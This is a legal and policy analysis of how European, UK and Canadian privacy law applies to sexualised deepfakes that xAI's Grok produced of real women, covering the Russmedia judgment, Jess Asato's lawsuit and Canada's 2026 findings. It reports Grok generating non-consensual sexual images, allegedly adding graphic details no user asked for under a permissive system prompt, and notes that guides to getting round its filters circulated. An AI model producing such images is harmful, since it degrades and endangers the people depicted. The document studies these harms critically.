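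By early December 2026 the working group had apparently not published a more detailed text on AI-generated imagery. It is too early to call this a failure, because the concluding statement on scraping took 14 months, and the same interval from the joint statement would end in April 2027. But regulators spent those 14 months in talks they had invited, and the joint statement contains no comparable invitation. A change of leadership could also slow the work, because the terms of the five co-chairs and the secretariat end in December 2026. Whoever leads the group next will have to decide whether to write to the companies that make image generators, as the group did to social networks in 2023.

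## Does data protection law cover a fabricated picture, and who must answer for it?

The signatories reminded companies to follow data protection law but did not explain how it applies to a fabricated body. Most of the European signatories apply the GDPR or a similar law, such as the UK's version, which uses the same article numbers. The GDPR also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A realistic fake of a recognisable woman is almost certainly her personal data under the GDPR. It is less certain who must answer for the picture, although a recent judgment makes it hard for a company to put all the blame on the person who typed the request.

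### Is an invented picture personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". An edited photo of a woman usually keeps her face, which is enough for friends and colleagues to identify her. *ICO & Ofcom investigations into Grok*, a law firm's commentary by Tajuddin, Bell and Ludlam, counts a person's likeness among the personal data in AI-generated images.

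The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reads the definition of personal data broadly. In *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), it repeated that personal data can include opinions as well as facts. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A faked nude of a woman contains her face, whoever requested it usually chose her deliberately, and she suffers the effects when people recognise her.

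The main objection to applying data protection law is that the picture records nothing true about the person it shows. Unlike a leaked medical file, which discloses a fact, a generated body reflects only what a model learnt from pictures of other people. *Right to Be Forgotten in the Deepfake Era*, a legal article, describes such content as "based on data that never existed". One could argue that a faked nude is closer to a cruel drawing than to a record, and that defamation or criminal law should deal with it.

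The GDPR covers false information. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take reasonable steps to erase or correct data that are not. This rule would have nothing to apply to if false information were not personal data. For example, a credit agency that records a debt a woman never had holds personal data about her, and she can object because the record is wrong. In Singapore, whose regulator signed the joint statement, the Personal Data Protection Act explicitly covers data about an identifiable individual "whether true or not".

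The accuracy rule is more useful for showing that data protection law applies than for proving a breach. *Accuracy, suitability and quality of data in processing personal data*, by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, ties accuracy to the purpose of the processing. GDPR Local's *GDPR Accuracy Principle* explains that in the UK, "inaccurate" means incorrect or misleading about a matter of fact. Nobody who sees @Grok answer the request "put her in a bikini" beneath a photo is misled about what the woman was wearing. A company could therefore argue that such an obvious fake is not inaccurate, though it would still need a lawful reason to use her face. It could not make the same argument about a convincing fake video of a shopkeeper taking a bribe.

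The Russmedia case does not completely settle whether deepfakes are personal data, because it concerned genuine photographs of a woman next to a false claim about her, and nobody disputed that these were personal data. An argument that deepfakes are not personal data would still have to overcome both the wide definition of that term and the accuracy rule, and it seems unlikely to succeed when the face is recognisable.

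### When is the picture sensitive data?

Article 9 prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including data about a person's health, political opinions, religious beliefs or sex life, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception is the person's explicit consent. If a fake counts as sensitive data, a company's business interests alone cannot justify using it.

A face does not usually bring a picture into this category. Article 9 covers biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, but Privacy Company's *Deepfakes and the GDPR* explains that photographs count only when specific technical means, such as facial recognition, make that identification possible. The consultancy applies the same reasoning to deepfakes. An image generator can copy a face into a new scene without identifying the person.

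Law professor Woods (2025) explains in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that the judges in Russmedia treated a claim about a woman's sex life as sensitive data whether or not it was true. The same reasoning should cover a realistic fake of a woman having sex, because of what it suggests about her. Woods considers non-consensual intimate imagery clearly sensitive but notes that the limits of the category are uncertain.

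Many Grok pictures are borderline cases. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualised images includes pictures of people in underwear and swimwear, and a picture of a woman in a bikini reveals little about her sex life. A company could also argue that nobody would take an obvious fake as a claim about her, whereas readers could have believed the Russmedia advertisement. However, the CJEU interprets Article 9 broadly, and the wording of a request can make the sexual purpose clear. The GDPR protects the woman in either case, but its strictest duties may not apply to every picture.

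### One holiday photo, three stages

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photo on a social network. A stranger uploads it to an image generator and asks for a sexualised version, which appears online. Companies use personal data when they train the model, when they edit her photo and when they publish the result, and they need a legal justification each time.

**Training.** xAI trained Aurora on billions of examples from the internet, which presumably included many photographs of identifiable people. Collecting and copying such photographs counts as processing. The woman's own photo need not be among them, because the stranger supplies it later. Training mainly affects the people whose pictures the model learnt from to generate bodies, and some of them may never have agreed to have those pictures published.

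Article 6 lists six legal bases for processing. A developer cannot realistically ask everyone in a large collection of web pictures for consent, so it will usually rely on "legitimate interests". This basis has three tests: the developer must have a lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override that interest.

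In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interests can justify training an AI model, depending on facts such as what people could reasonably expect when they put their data online. The EDPB also said that a trained model can contain personal data even though it stores numbers rather than photographs. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could obtain personal data from its training set, either by attacking the model or through ordinary queries. A company that deploys another developer's model should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

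The opinion helps little with deepfakes because the EDPB did not analyse sensitive data, the design duty or impact assessments. The Board covered sensitive data in its draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, adopted on 7 July 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the Board does not regard incidental collection of sensitive data as automatically unlawful if the developer can demonstrate safeguards before, during and after training. Filters help, as do measures that stop a model memorising its training examples. A developer that deliberately gathered pornography to teach a model nudity would struggle to show that the collection was incidental. The guidelines could still change, since the public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Europrivacy, a GDPR certification scheme.

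Data protection law applies most clearly to the uploaded photo, because the photo is real and the GDPR's definition of processing includes "adaptation or alteration". If a company relies on consent, the woman in the photo must give it. The stranger who uploaded the photo cannot consent for her by ticking a box in the terms of service. A contract with the stranger is not a legal basis either, because the person whose data the company uses must be a party to the contract.

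That leaves legitimate interests, which the law firm Mills & Reeve identifies as the most relevant basis for AI-generated content. This basis could easily justify removing someone else's car from the background of the holiday photo, but it could not plausibly justify digitally undressing the woman, because her interests would override the stranger's amusement and the company's wish for customers.

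Article 5 of the GDPR also requires companies to treat people fairly and not to reuse their data for incompatible purposes. People post holiday photos for friends and followers, and few would expect a company to turn one into sexual material. Posting the photo publicly changes little in Europe. Article 9 has an exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the person in the photo published only the original. Singapore's law protects people less here, because it lets organisations use publicly available personal data without consent, though only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

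Because the same photo can lead to a lawful edit or an unlawful one, a company has to tell the two apart before it makes the picture. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires companies to build suitable safeguards into a system when they plan it and keep them in place while it runs. The duty depends on cost, available technology and the seriousness of the risk, so one harmful picture does not automatically prove a breach.

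Article 25 also requires that, by default, personal data not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. X's design in December 2025 is hard to reconcile with this, because @Grok's replies in public threads were public by default and people who posted photos could not opt out of the "Edit Image" button. The woman had not chosen to publish the altered photo, even though X could reply that she had made the original public.

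Article 35 of the GDPR requires a privacy impact assessment, formally a "data protection impact assessment", before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people. The company must describe what it plans to do, explain why it is necessary, and assess the risks and the measures against them. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, the company must consult the regulator before it starts. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a voluntary system in which companies discuss new AI products with the commission's staff before launch, so that both sides can find serious risks early.

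An assessment for the "Edit Image" button should have been easy to start, because the most obvious misuse was already public knowledge. Journalists had reported seven months earlier that users were asking @Grok to "remove her clothes". A company cannot deal with such a risk just by prohibiting the misuse in its terms of service.

Much depends on design, but the fines do not fully reflect this. Breaches of the basic principles in Articles 5, 6 and 9 carry a maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while breaches of the duties on design and impact assessments carry half that. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* gives the top UK fine as £17.5 million or 4% of turnover. A regulator can usually allege both kinds of breach, since a badly designed generator will also process photos unfairly.

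Generating the fake and posting it are further acts of processing, and both need a legal basis. If the picture counts as sensitive data, the company needs the woman's explicit consent or another exception in Article 9. The processing is also unfair to her, because she may first hear about the picture from a follower. She has a right to have it erased, but other people may have copied it by the time she asks.

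The company is also responsible for a picture that the stranger keeps in a private chat, because it processed her face to make the picture. This matters for Grok, whose private service produced the more graphic material.

### The user, the developer and the platform

Most of these duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of the processing. For an AI picture, that could be the user who asked for it, the developer of the model or the platform where it appears.

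The user chooses the woman, the photo and the result, so there is a good case for treating him as a controller. However, the GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". In *Lindqvist* (2003), the CJEU held that this exemption did not cover what a Swedish church volunteer had written about her colleagues on a website, because it was accessible to an indefinite number of people. A stranger who gets @Grok to post a fake in a public thread therefore cannot rely on the exemption. Someone who makes the same picture privately and never shares it might be able to, although he may be committing a crime.

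The exemption would not protect the company in that second case, because the GDPR's introductory text says the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for household processing. Otherwise a company could escape the law by selling its image generator only for private use.

The developer is a controller for the training, since it chose the pictures and decided how to use them. Its role in later edits depends on how it provides the model. If an advertising agency rents an AI model and sends it photographs, the agency will normally be the controller and the developer may be only a processor, a company that handles data on someone else's instructions and has fewer duties. A developer has much more say over the processing if it runs its own public chatbot, writes the chatbot's standing instructions and decides which requests to refuse.

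The platform decides where the edit button appears and who can see the results. X was also unusually directly involved, because its @Grok account both made the picture and posted it. The ICO (2026) is investigating X's Irish company and X.AI LLC together, which suggests that the UK regulator considers both potentially responsible.

Organisations can be joint controllers even if they do not share responsibility equally or make decisions together. Under Article 82, someone who suffers harm can claim full compensation from any controller involved, unless that controller proves it was in no way responsible. The woman in the holiday photo can therefore sue the company without finding the stranger, and the company can try to recover part of the money from him. Canada has no identical concept of a controller, and its Commissioner examined the companies' responsibility mainly by asking whether they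 had consent and an appropriate purpose.

### The Russmedia judgment

In the leading European case on platforms, an unidentified person used a Romanian marketplace website on 1 August 2018 to advertise a woman, without her consent, as offering sexual services. The advertisement included her real photographs and telephone number. The website's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

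A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. A second court reversed the award on the grounds that Russmedia was merely hosting someone else's content. On a further appeal, the judges asked the CJEU to explain the law. It ruled on 2 December 2025, three weeks before the "Edit Image" button appeared on X.

The CJEU found that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement, even though a user had written it. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the advertisement reached the public only because of the marketplace. Russmedia also had its own commercial purposes. Its terms let it copy, modify and distribute what users posted and pass it to partners. It allowed anonymous advertisements and decided how they were presented.

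Before publishing an advertisement, the marketplace therefore had to check whether it contained sensitive data and, if so, whether the advertiser was the person described. If the advertiser was someone else, the marketplace had to refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser could show that the person had explicitly consented or that another exception applied. It also had to take measures against unlawful copying by other sites. Russmedia could not avoid these duties under the EU's exemption for hosting companies, which generally protects a host that promptly removes illegal material once it knows about it.

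Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Fritz and Pfleger (2025), in *CJEU in Russmedia Digital*, see a fundamental change in the role of online platforms. LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as "landmark" GDPR judgment* urges caution because the case involved a marketplace, sensitive data and a severe breach of privacy. Woods notes that many other services have broad terms, permit anonymous posts and earn money from advertising. She reads the court's reasons as alternatives, so any one might be enough, but says it is unclear how many a service must meet.

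EU law forbids governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor everything users post, yet a platform can hardly find sensitive data without looking through all the posts. The CJEU said that the checks did not amount to general monitoring but, as Woods notes, did not explain why. The EDPB adopted guidelines on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), but Woods says they mainly cover the Act's effects on data protection and not the reverse.

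This problem is smaller for an image generator than for a marketplace. X would have to search a vast number of uploads to find fakes that people had made elsewhere. For a picture that @Grok creates, the company already has the photo, the written request and the account that sent it, and it can refuse before making the picture. The argument that it only hosts what others create is also weakest for these pictures, because its own account posts them. Russmedia was a controller even though it had written nothing, so a company that makes and posts the picture is in a worse position.

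### Jess Asato's claim against xAI

An English court may be the first to apply these ideas to Grok. On 3 June 2026, Jess Asato, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, sued xAI in the High Court over pictures that users had made of her in January. She had criticised sexual deepfakes on X, and within days users were asking Grok for pictures of her. The results included pictures of her in a bikini and a video of her being drugged with chloroform and prepared for a sexual assault, according to *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026). She told the AP that she wanted a precedent on companies' liability for the design of AI systems (*UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company*, 2026).

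Asato relies on data protection law and on misuse of private information, a separate claim in English law for people who had a reasonable expectation of privacy. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that she alleges breaches of Articles 5, 6, 9, 21 (the right to object) and 25 of the UK GDPR. She names xAI as controller for Grok's design, training and instructions and for the images it published.

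Much of her case concerns Grok's system prompt, the instructions xAI gives the model before any user request. Her lawyers say xAI used the prompt to tell Grok that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should "assume good intent". They also say that the assault video, which started from a television interview, contained details no user had asked for, such as men pulling up her clothing. If she proves this, xAI will find it hard to argue that users alone determined the result.

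xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, denies liability. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a Reuters report, describes its defence of 29 October. The company says it removed pictures that broke its terms, including the chloroform video. It argues that reasonable viewers would understand the remaining ones to be fictitious and implausible, so Asato could not expect privacy in them. On data protection, its arguments include that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

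The argument about fiction is directed at the privacy claim and has some force there, because an obvious fake discloses no secret. But in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), one Court of Appeal judge said the question was whether information was private, not whether it was true. Asato's solicitor, Lucie Audibert, argues in Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case* that making an image look exactly like someone in order to degrade her is a misuse of private information. Even if xAI wins on this point, the pictures could still be Asato's personal data, because that depends on whether viewers can identify her.

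The argument about prompts is weaker. A controller determines the purposes and means of processing, and it can do so without choosing every instruction. A company that builds the model, decides which requests it will refuse and publishes the output has considerable influence over the means. Asato also says the company admits rewriting users' requests to add graphic details, which would mean it determined part of the content.

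In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that the company was itself facing claims that responsibility lay with xAI. The two positions do not strictly conflict, because a user and a company can both be liable for the same picture.

The High Court may take account of Russmedia but is not bound by it, because the CJEU issued the judgment after 2020. Woods also cites an older Northern Irish case which suggested that the hosting exemption could apply to data protection claims. According to Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI*, English judges have not yet tested data protection law on the output of generative AI, but the firm sees signs that similar claims will follow. A win for Asato could therefore matter to many other people, while a loss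 on the hosting exemption would leave UK law weaker than EU law.

Asato also wants the court to make xAI delete every copy and take "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot make images of her. xAI says she is not entitled to such an order. The order could be awkward to carry out, because a filter that blocks pictures of Asato has to recognise her face, which would probably involve biometric data. She could consent to that, but not everyone would want to register their face with xAI to be protected. A block on sexualised edits of any real person would avoid this problem.

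### Journalism, art and satire

Data protection law would be dangerous if it required consent for every realistic picture of a politician. Article 85 of the GDPR therefore requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Where necessary, they must exempt journalism and academic, artistic and literary work from many of the GDPR's rules. The article does not mention satire, but satire will often qualify as artistic expression.

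The details vary by country. To rely on the exemption in the UK, a publisher must reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest and that following the rule in question would be incompatible with its journalism or art. In Brazil, whose regulator also signed the statement, data protection law does not apply at all to processing for exclusively journalistic or artistic purposes. In *Buivids* (2019), the CJEU held that a man who had filmed police officers in Latvia and put the video on YouTube might be able to rely on the exemption for journalism, even though he was not a professional journalist.

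The exemptions probably protect a realistic AI video that mocks a president, and there is a good chance they also protect a news organisation's clearly labelled reconstruction of a politician's private meeting. A reconstruction that viewers would take for real footage is harder to defend, because it could mislead them about what happened. Someone who asked for a sexual picture of Asato would struggle to show that it contributed to any public debate or that her loss of privacy was necessary, even if they called it satire.

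These exceptions make the design duty harder to apply. A company that runs an image generator cannot tell from a short request whether the user is a satirist or a harasser. It could refuse every realistic picture of a public figure, but this would also block lawful satire. Refusing sexualised edits of real people is easier to justify, because few of them have a plausible journalistic or artistic purpose.

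### The rules behind the four principles

For companies under the GDPR, much of what the four principles ask is already compulsory, although the match is looser for transparency and children.

| Principle in the joint statement | Main GDPR rules | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Robust safeguards | Articles 24, 25, 32 and 35 | Measures that suit the risk, from the design stage onwards, and an impact assessment for high-risk uses. No fixed success rate for filters. |
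| Meaningful transparency | Articles 5 and 12–14 | Clear information for people about how a company uses their data. No general duty to publish a system's capabilities or acceptable uses. |
| Removal of harmful content | Article 17 | Erasure "without undue delay" when a company has processed the data unlawfully, subject to exceptions. |
| Protection of children | Articles 6, 12 and 25 | Extra weight for children's interests, clear language in information for them, and safeguards that reflect the risks to them. No general duty to inform teachers. |

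## What did Canada's investigation of Grok find?

On 11 June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X Corp. and xAI had broken PIPEDA, Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would not consider appropriate. Both companies disagreed. The findings, numbered 2026-004, are probably the most detailed official application of privacy law to an image generator so far, since Jess Asato's claim in the English High Court is still undecided. The Commissioner's office co-chairs the enforcement working group and had signed the joint statement less than four months earlier, so the findings give some idea of what one leading signatory means by "robust safeguards".

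### A quick and narrow investigation

When the Grok pictures appeared, Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne was already investigating X Corp.'s use of Canadians' personal information to train AI models, a case he had opened in February 2025 after a complaint. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026), he decided on 14 January to expand the investigation to deepfakes, told the companies the same day, and announced the expansion on 15 January along with a related investigation of xAI. The June findings do not cover AI training.

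Dufresne finished the investigation in just under five months. He wrote a single report on both companies to save time, and he considered only sexualised deepfakes. He relied mainly on the companies' written answers and public sources, and the report describes no tests of Grok by his own staff.

Both companies are based in the United States, but PIPEDA applies to foreign companies with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, and Dufresne found that both had one. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users in Canada and xAI about 1.3 million, counting only users from whom they can earn money. Both companies sell subscriptions in Canada and can process pictures of Canadians who have never used either service.

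### Consent

PIPEDA defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". Dufresne reasoned that a deepfake appears to be about a specific person, so it is that person's information even if the content is false. European law probably leads to the same conclusion, but Dufresne applied it to images that Grok itself had made. He examined only sexualised images, but his reasoning would also cover other deepfakes, such as a fake video of a shopkeeper taking a bribe.

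PIPEDA generally requires people's knowledge and consent, but the form of consent can vary. Under the Commissioner's guidelines, a company generally needs express consent (a clear and specific yes) if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm. Dufresne found that all three conditions applied. People who post a holiday photo do not expect a stranger to have it turned into sexual material, and some never posted the photo themselves. The possible harms include damage to reputation and mental health, lost job opportunities and sextortion (blackmail with sexual pictures).

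His argument on sensitivity is the least convincing of the three. He wrote that sexualised deepfakes disclose deeply personal physical characteristics, but an invented body discloses nothing about the real one. His conclusion still holds because the other two grounds do not depend on this argument. For the same reason, Canadian law largely avoids the European difficulty over whether a faked bikini picture counts as sensitive data.

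X Corp. and xAI told Dufresne that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people in the pictures. They argued that obtaining it was not their job, because "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". X Corp. said that when someone tells @Grok to make an image, any use of personal information is "initiated and determined by the user". xAI likewise said that the person who typed the prompt was the one who collected, used or disclosed the information. Both companies also argued that PIPEDA's consent rules did not cover the pictures, because users make them for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

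Dufresne based his answer partly on the companies' own privacy policies. xAI tells users in its policy that it may collect their prompts, files and images, as well as Grok's responses, whether or not the information is about the user. X Corp.'s policy covers posts and interactions with other people's content. A company that openly collects a photo to provide its service can hardly claim that only the user collected it. Users supply the photo and the request, but the companies developed the tool, host it and offer it as part of a business. Dufresne therefore held them accountable for what the tool produced and responsible for ensuring valid consent.

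Dufresne spent less time on PIPEDA's exemptions. The exemption for personal purposes protects individuals, and the artistic exemption protects an organisation only if it has no other purpose. Companies that sell subscriptions do not fit either well. Dufresne only pointed to their commercial activities without explaining further, so a court might want a fuller answer.

The companies' wording also weakens their position, because "primary" responsibility does not rule out others sharing it. Samra, a lawyer at the Canadian firm Gowling WLG, takes the findings to mean that AI developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. In Bryant's report on the press conference, *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, Dufresne accepts that criminal law should deal with some of what users do, but argues that it mostly acts after the harm, whereas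 the company can prevent it.

### An appropriate purpose

Subsection 5(3) of PIPEDA separately limits organisations to purposes "that a reasonable person would consider are appropriate in the circumstances". Dufresne applied four tests from a Federal Court case, *Turner v. Telus Communications*, which concern the sensitivity of the information, the company's business need, the availability of less intrusive means, and the balance between lost privacy and benefits. On sensitivity, he repeated what he had said about consent.

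Dufresne accepted that an image generator served a legitimate business interest, but not that this interest extended to a tool that allowed sexualised deepfakes of real people. xAI had said its purpose was to provide AI services, and X Corp. had said its purpose was to connect users, advertisers, creators and businesses. Both companies said they had never intended to generate such deepfakes.

This is the most debatable step in the findings, because Dufresne judged the purpose partly by what the service could do. Ordinary photo-editing software can also produce a faked nude, and few people would call that its maker's purpose. Judging by capability alone would make every image generator with an imperfect filter illegal, but Dufresne also relied on poor risk assessment, weak safeguards and a slow response. A company that had tested its filters thoroughly and still missed an occasional picture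 would have a much better defence.

The test of less intrusive means is whether a company could have achieved the same ends with less harm to privacy, at comparable cost and with comparable benefits. Dufresne found that safeguards built in before launch would probably have prevented the harmful pictures while leaving users with an image editor. He gave no cost figures. The companies introduced new blocks within weeks and kept the image generator running, which supports his finding to some extent.

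To assess proportionality, the Privacy Commissioner weighed the service's benefits against the risk of serious harm and the lack of any consent process or effective safeguards. He conceded that checking consent might be impractical on a general social network or a freely accessible chatbot, but he did not accept this as a reason to lower the companies' obligations, because they had created the difficulty by choosing to release the tool in that form. A company that cannot verify consent has to prevent the images from being made. In practice, complying with the findings means blocking sexualised edits of real people much more than adding a consent form.

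Under Dufresne, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada had already investigated Aylo, which operates Pornhub, over intimate images shared without consent. The office holds that pornography sites need rigorous measures to ensure that everyone shown in a user's upload has agreed. The Grok findings extend this concern from publishing real images to generating false ones. They do not rule out sexual deepfakes of people who consent, and Dufresne thought the companies' terms did not clearly prohibit such deepfakes.

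### What the companies had assessed

Both companies had written privacy impact assessments, but neither assessment properly covered a powerful photo editor that posts its results in public.

X Corp. had assessed Aurora but did not add its successor, Grok Imagine, to the assessment until March 2026, eight months after the new model's release and well after the scandal. The updated assessment mentioned an "Incident Response Protocol" but did not describe it. X Corp. wrote that the December incident "evidences the effectiveness" of this protocol, but Dufresne disagreed.

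xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It argued that @Grok involved no new data processing and was just "an alternative means of access" to existing services, one that generated content and one that posted it. Dufresne agreed about the processing but still thought that @Grok needed its own assessment, because everyone who can see a thread can see the picture. Other developers should take note of this. The same model, photo and prompt can present a very different risk when the result appears beneath the victim's own post instead of in a private chat.

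xAI had foreseen some misuse. Its assessment said that people could use the model to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its other safeguards, it relied on limiting how many requests people could make without logging in, so that persistent abusers would need an account that xAI could ban. It considered the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. According to Dufresne, it never considered that large numbers of users might make them. The limit on anonymous requests could have done little about @Grok in any case, because people need an X account to tag it.

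These defects counted as evidence that the companies had released the tool without understanding its risks, but were not breaches in themselves. PIPEDA, unlike the GDPR, does not explicitly require private companies to write impact assessments. In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026), Dufresne called for a Canadian law that would require them.

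### How quickly the companies reacted

X Corp. says that it activated its crisis protocol on 28 December, and that both companies immediately began searching for pictures that broke their rules. The main technical changes took longer:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | The companies start sweeps for prohibited content. |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocks prompts to @Grok that would produce sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and limits image generation through the account to X's paying subscribers. |
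| 14 January 2026 | xAI extends the block on such prompts to Grok on X and to the standalone app and website. |
| 16 and 22 January 2026 | X Corp. issues stricter internal guidelines on unwanted sexual content. |

Dufresne called this response insufficient and too slow. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million pictures covers almost exactly the period between the crisis protocol and the first block. The extension came on 14 January, the day Dufresne told the companies about his investigation. California's attorney general also opened an investigation that day, so it is hard to say how much any single regulator contributed.

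In March 2026, X Corp. told Dufresne that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not give the starting total, so the number remaining is unknown. The figure also depends on how X Corp. detected violations, since better detection would raise the count even if the number of images stayed the same. xAI provided no figures on whether its measures had worked in the standalone app or on the website.

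Dufresne's only source for the halving of sexualized deepfake incidents was X Corp., though some press coverage reported it as fact. Bryant, for instance, writes that the companies' efforts "have reduced incidents of sexualized deepfakes by 50%". Dufresne also noted that users could still generate and share such deepfakes on X.

Independent data suggest a steeper fall in early January. AI Forensics put the share of sampled Grok images that showed people in minimal attire at 53% around New Year, and by 13 and 14 January it was about 10%. This figure is a share, not a count, and includes harmless swimwear, so it cannot confirm or refute X Corp.'s claim.

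X Corp. also said that, by 6 March, it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery after reports from users in Canada. This number is a poor guide to how many Canadians Grok harmed, because it leaves out images that nobody in Canada reported, reported images that X Corp. decided did not break its rules, and images that were never posted on X.

### The recommendations and the refusal

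Dufresne sent the companies his preliminary findings and recommended that they:

- immediately suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show him that their safeguards were sufficient to prevent sexualised deepfakes;
- set up, within six months, a formal process for anticipating and reducing other privacy problems in image tools and new products;
- give his office a yearly audit, by a qualified independent third party, of the safeguards on @Grok, Grok on X and the standalone service, with statistics on how well they work, until the problem is fully resolved;
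- show within six months that they regularly look for sexualised deepfakes that get past the safeguards, without waiting for an incident;
- report within three months on improvements that xAI was already exploring, such as prominent warnings to users and more audits, impact assessments and evaluations before release.

The companies refused to suspend Grok Imagine, saying their newer measures made this unnecessary. xAI had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing. It had stopped non-paying users from generating images and videos in the standalone service's Imagine tab, and limited what they could generate in its chat tab. It was also checking social media sites for prohibited content and testing a system that gives more weight to a prompt's context.

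They agreed to the other four recommendations, but said they already had formal processes for new products and would report on improvements to those processes. They also promised quarterly reports with statistics and supporting evidence.

Dufresne welcomed these commitments but found that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. He said they had mostly described what the measures "will improve" or aimed to improve. He had wanted a suspension to "press pause, fix the issue given the harms", according to a Canadian Press report carried by Lethbridge News Now. A suspension would have kept the tool offline until the companies could prove it was safe, whereas the arrangement they accepted lets people keep using it while the companies gather that proof.

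Dufresne recorded the complaints as "well-founded" and not resolved. His office can classify complaints as "conditionally resolved" when an organisation commits to its recommendations, but the companies had refused the most urgent one. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that Dufresne said xAI was still breaking the law, despite "good collaboration" with his office.

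The findings do not specify an acceptable failure rate. At the press conference, Dufresne said that sexualised deepfakes had to be "reduced to almost zero, if not zero". By that standard, even a filter that stopped 95% of Grok's sexualised pictures in early January would have failed. His remark is more specific than anything in the joint statement, but it is one regulator's comment to journalists, and other signatories may accept a higher failure rate.

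### No orders and no fines

"I can't force them to do it," Dufresne said of the suspension. Current law does not allow him to issue orders, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). He also cannot fine a company for breaking the privacy rules.

Dufresne's remaining option is to take the companies to the Federal Court, which can order an organisation to change its practices. PIPEDA normally allows one year for this, so he has until about June 2027. He said some cases go all the way to the Supreme Court, and described the route as "lengthy" and "expensive". For example, his office published its findings on Facebook and the Cambridge Analytica affair in April 2019, lost in the Federal Court in 2023, and won on appeal only in September 2024.

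Dufresne argues that a company has little reason to invest in privacy if breaking the law has no financial consequence. X Corp. and xAI made substantial changes without an order, but several governments were threatening them at the time, some with fines or outright blocks. The companies' responses to his recommendations fit his argument better, because they accepted audits, reports and new internal processes but refused the one measure that would have taken a product away from paying customers.

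### What followed

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), published the day after the findings, reports that Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still accessible on Grok's website that week. Some may have been old pictures that xAI had failed to remove, so they do not prove that its newest filters had failed. But guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. Clubic adds that SpaceX, in its stock market listing documents, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, none of which could come from a fine by the Canadian Commissioner.

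The deadlines for the follow-up reports run from the day the companies received the findings. If that was 11 June, the three-month report was due around 11 September, and the six-month documents are due around 11 December 2026. By early December, Dufresne's office had apparently published no progress report, quarterly statistics or audit. The companies may still have met their deadlines, because they promised the reports to the office and not to the public. Without published reports, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards have improved since June.

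The companies continued to stress the responsibility of users. In July, xAI sued a man in South Carolina, its first such case against a user, according to Stanciuc. In November, Oregon and Virginia alleged that SpaceX deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. Dufresne had not found this. He recorded the companies' statement that they never intended to produce such images, and based his findings on poor preparation. Those findings will seem too lenient if the states prove their allegation.

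On 15 June, four days after the findings, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new act. According to Gowling WLG, the maximum penalties would be C$10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater, and C$25 million or 5% for certain offences. Dufresne welcomed the bill's compulsory impact assessments and stronger enforcement powers in his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026).

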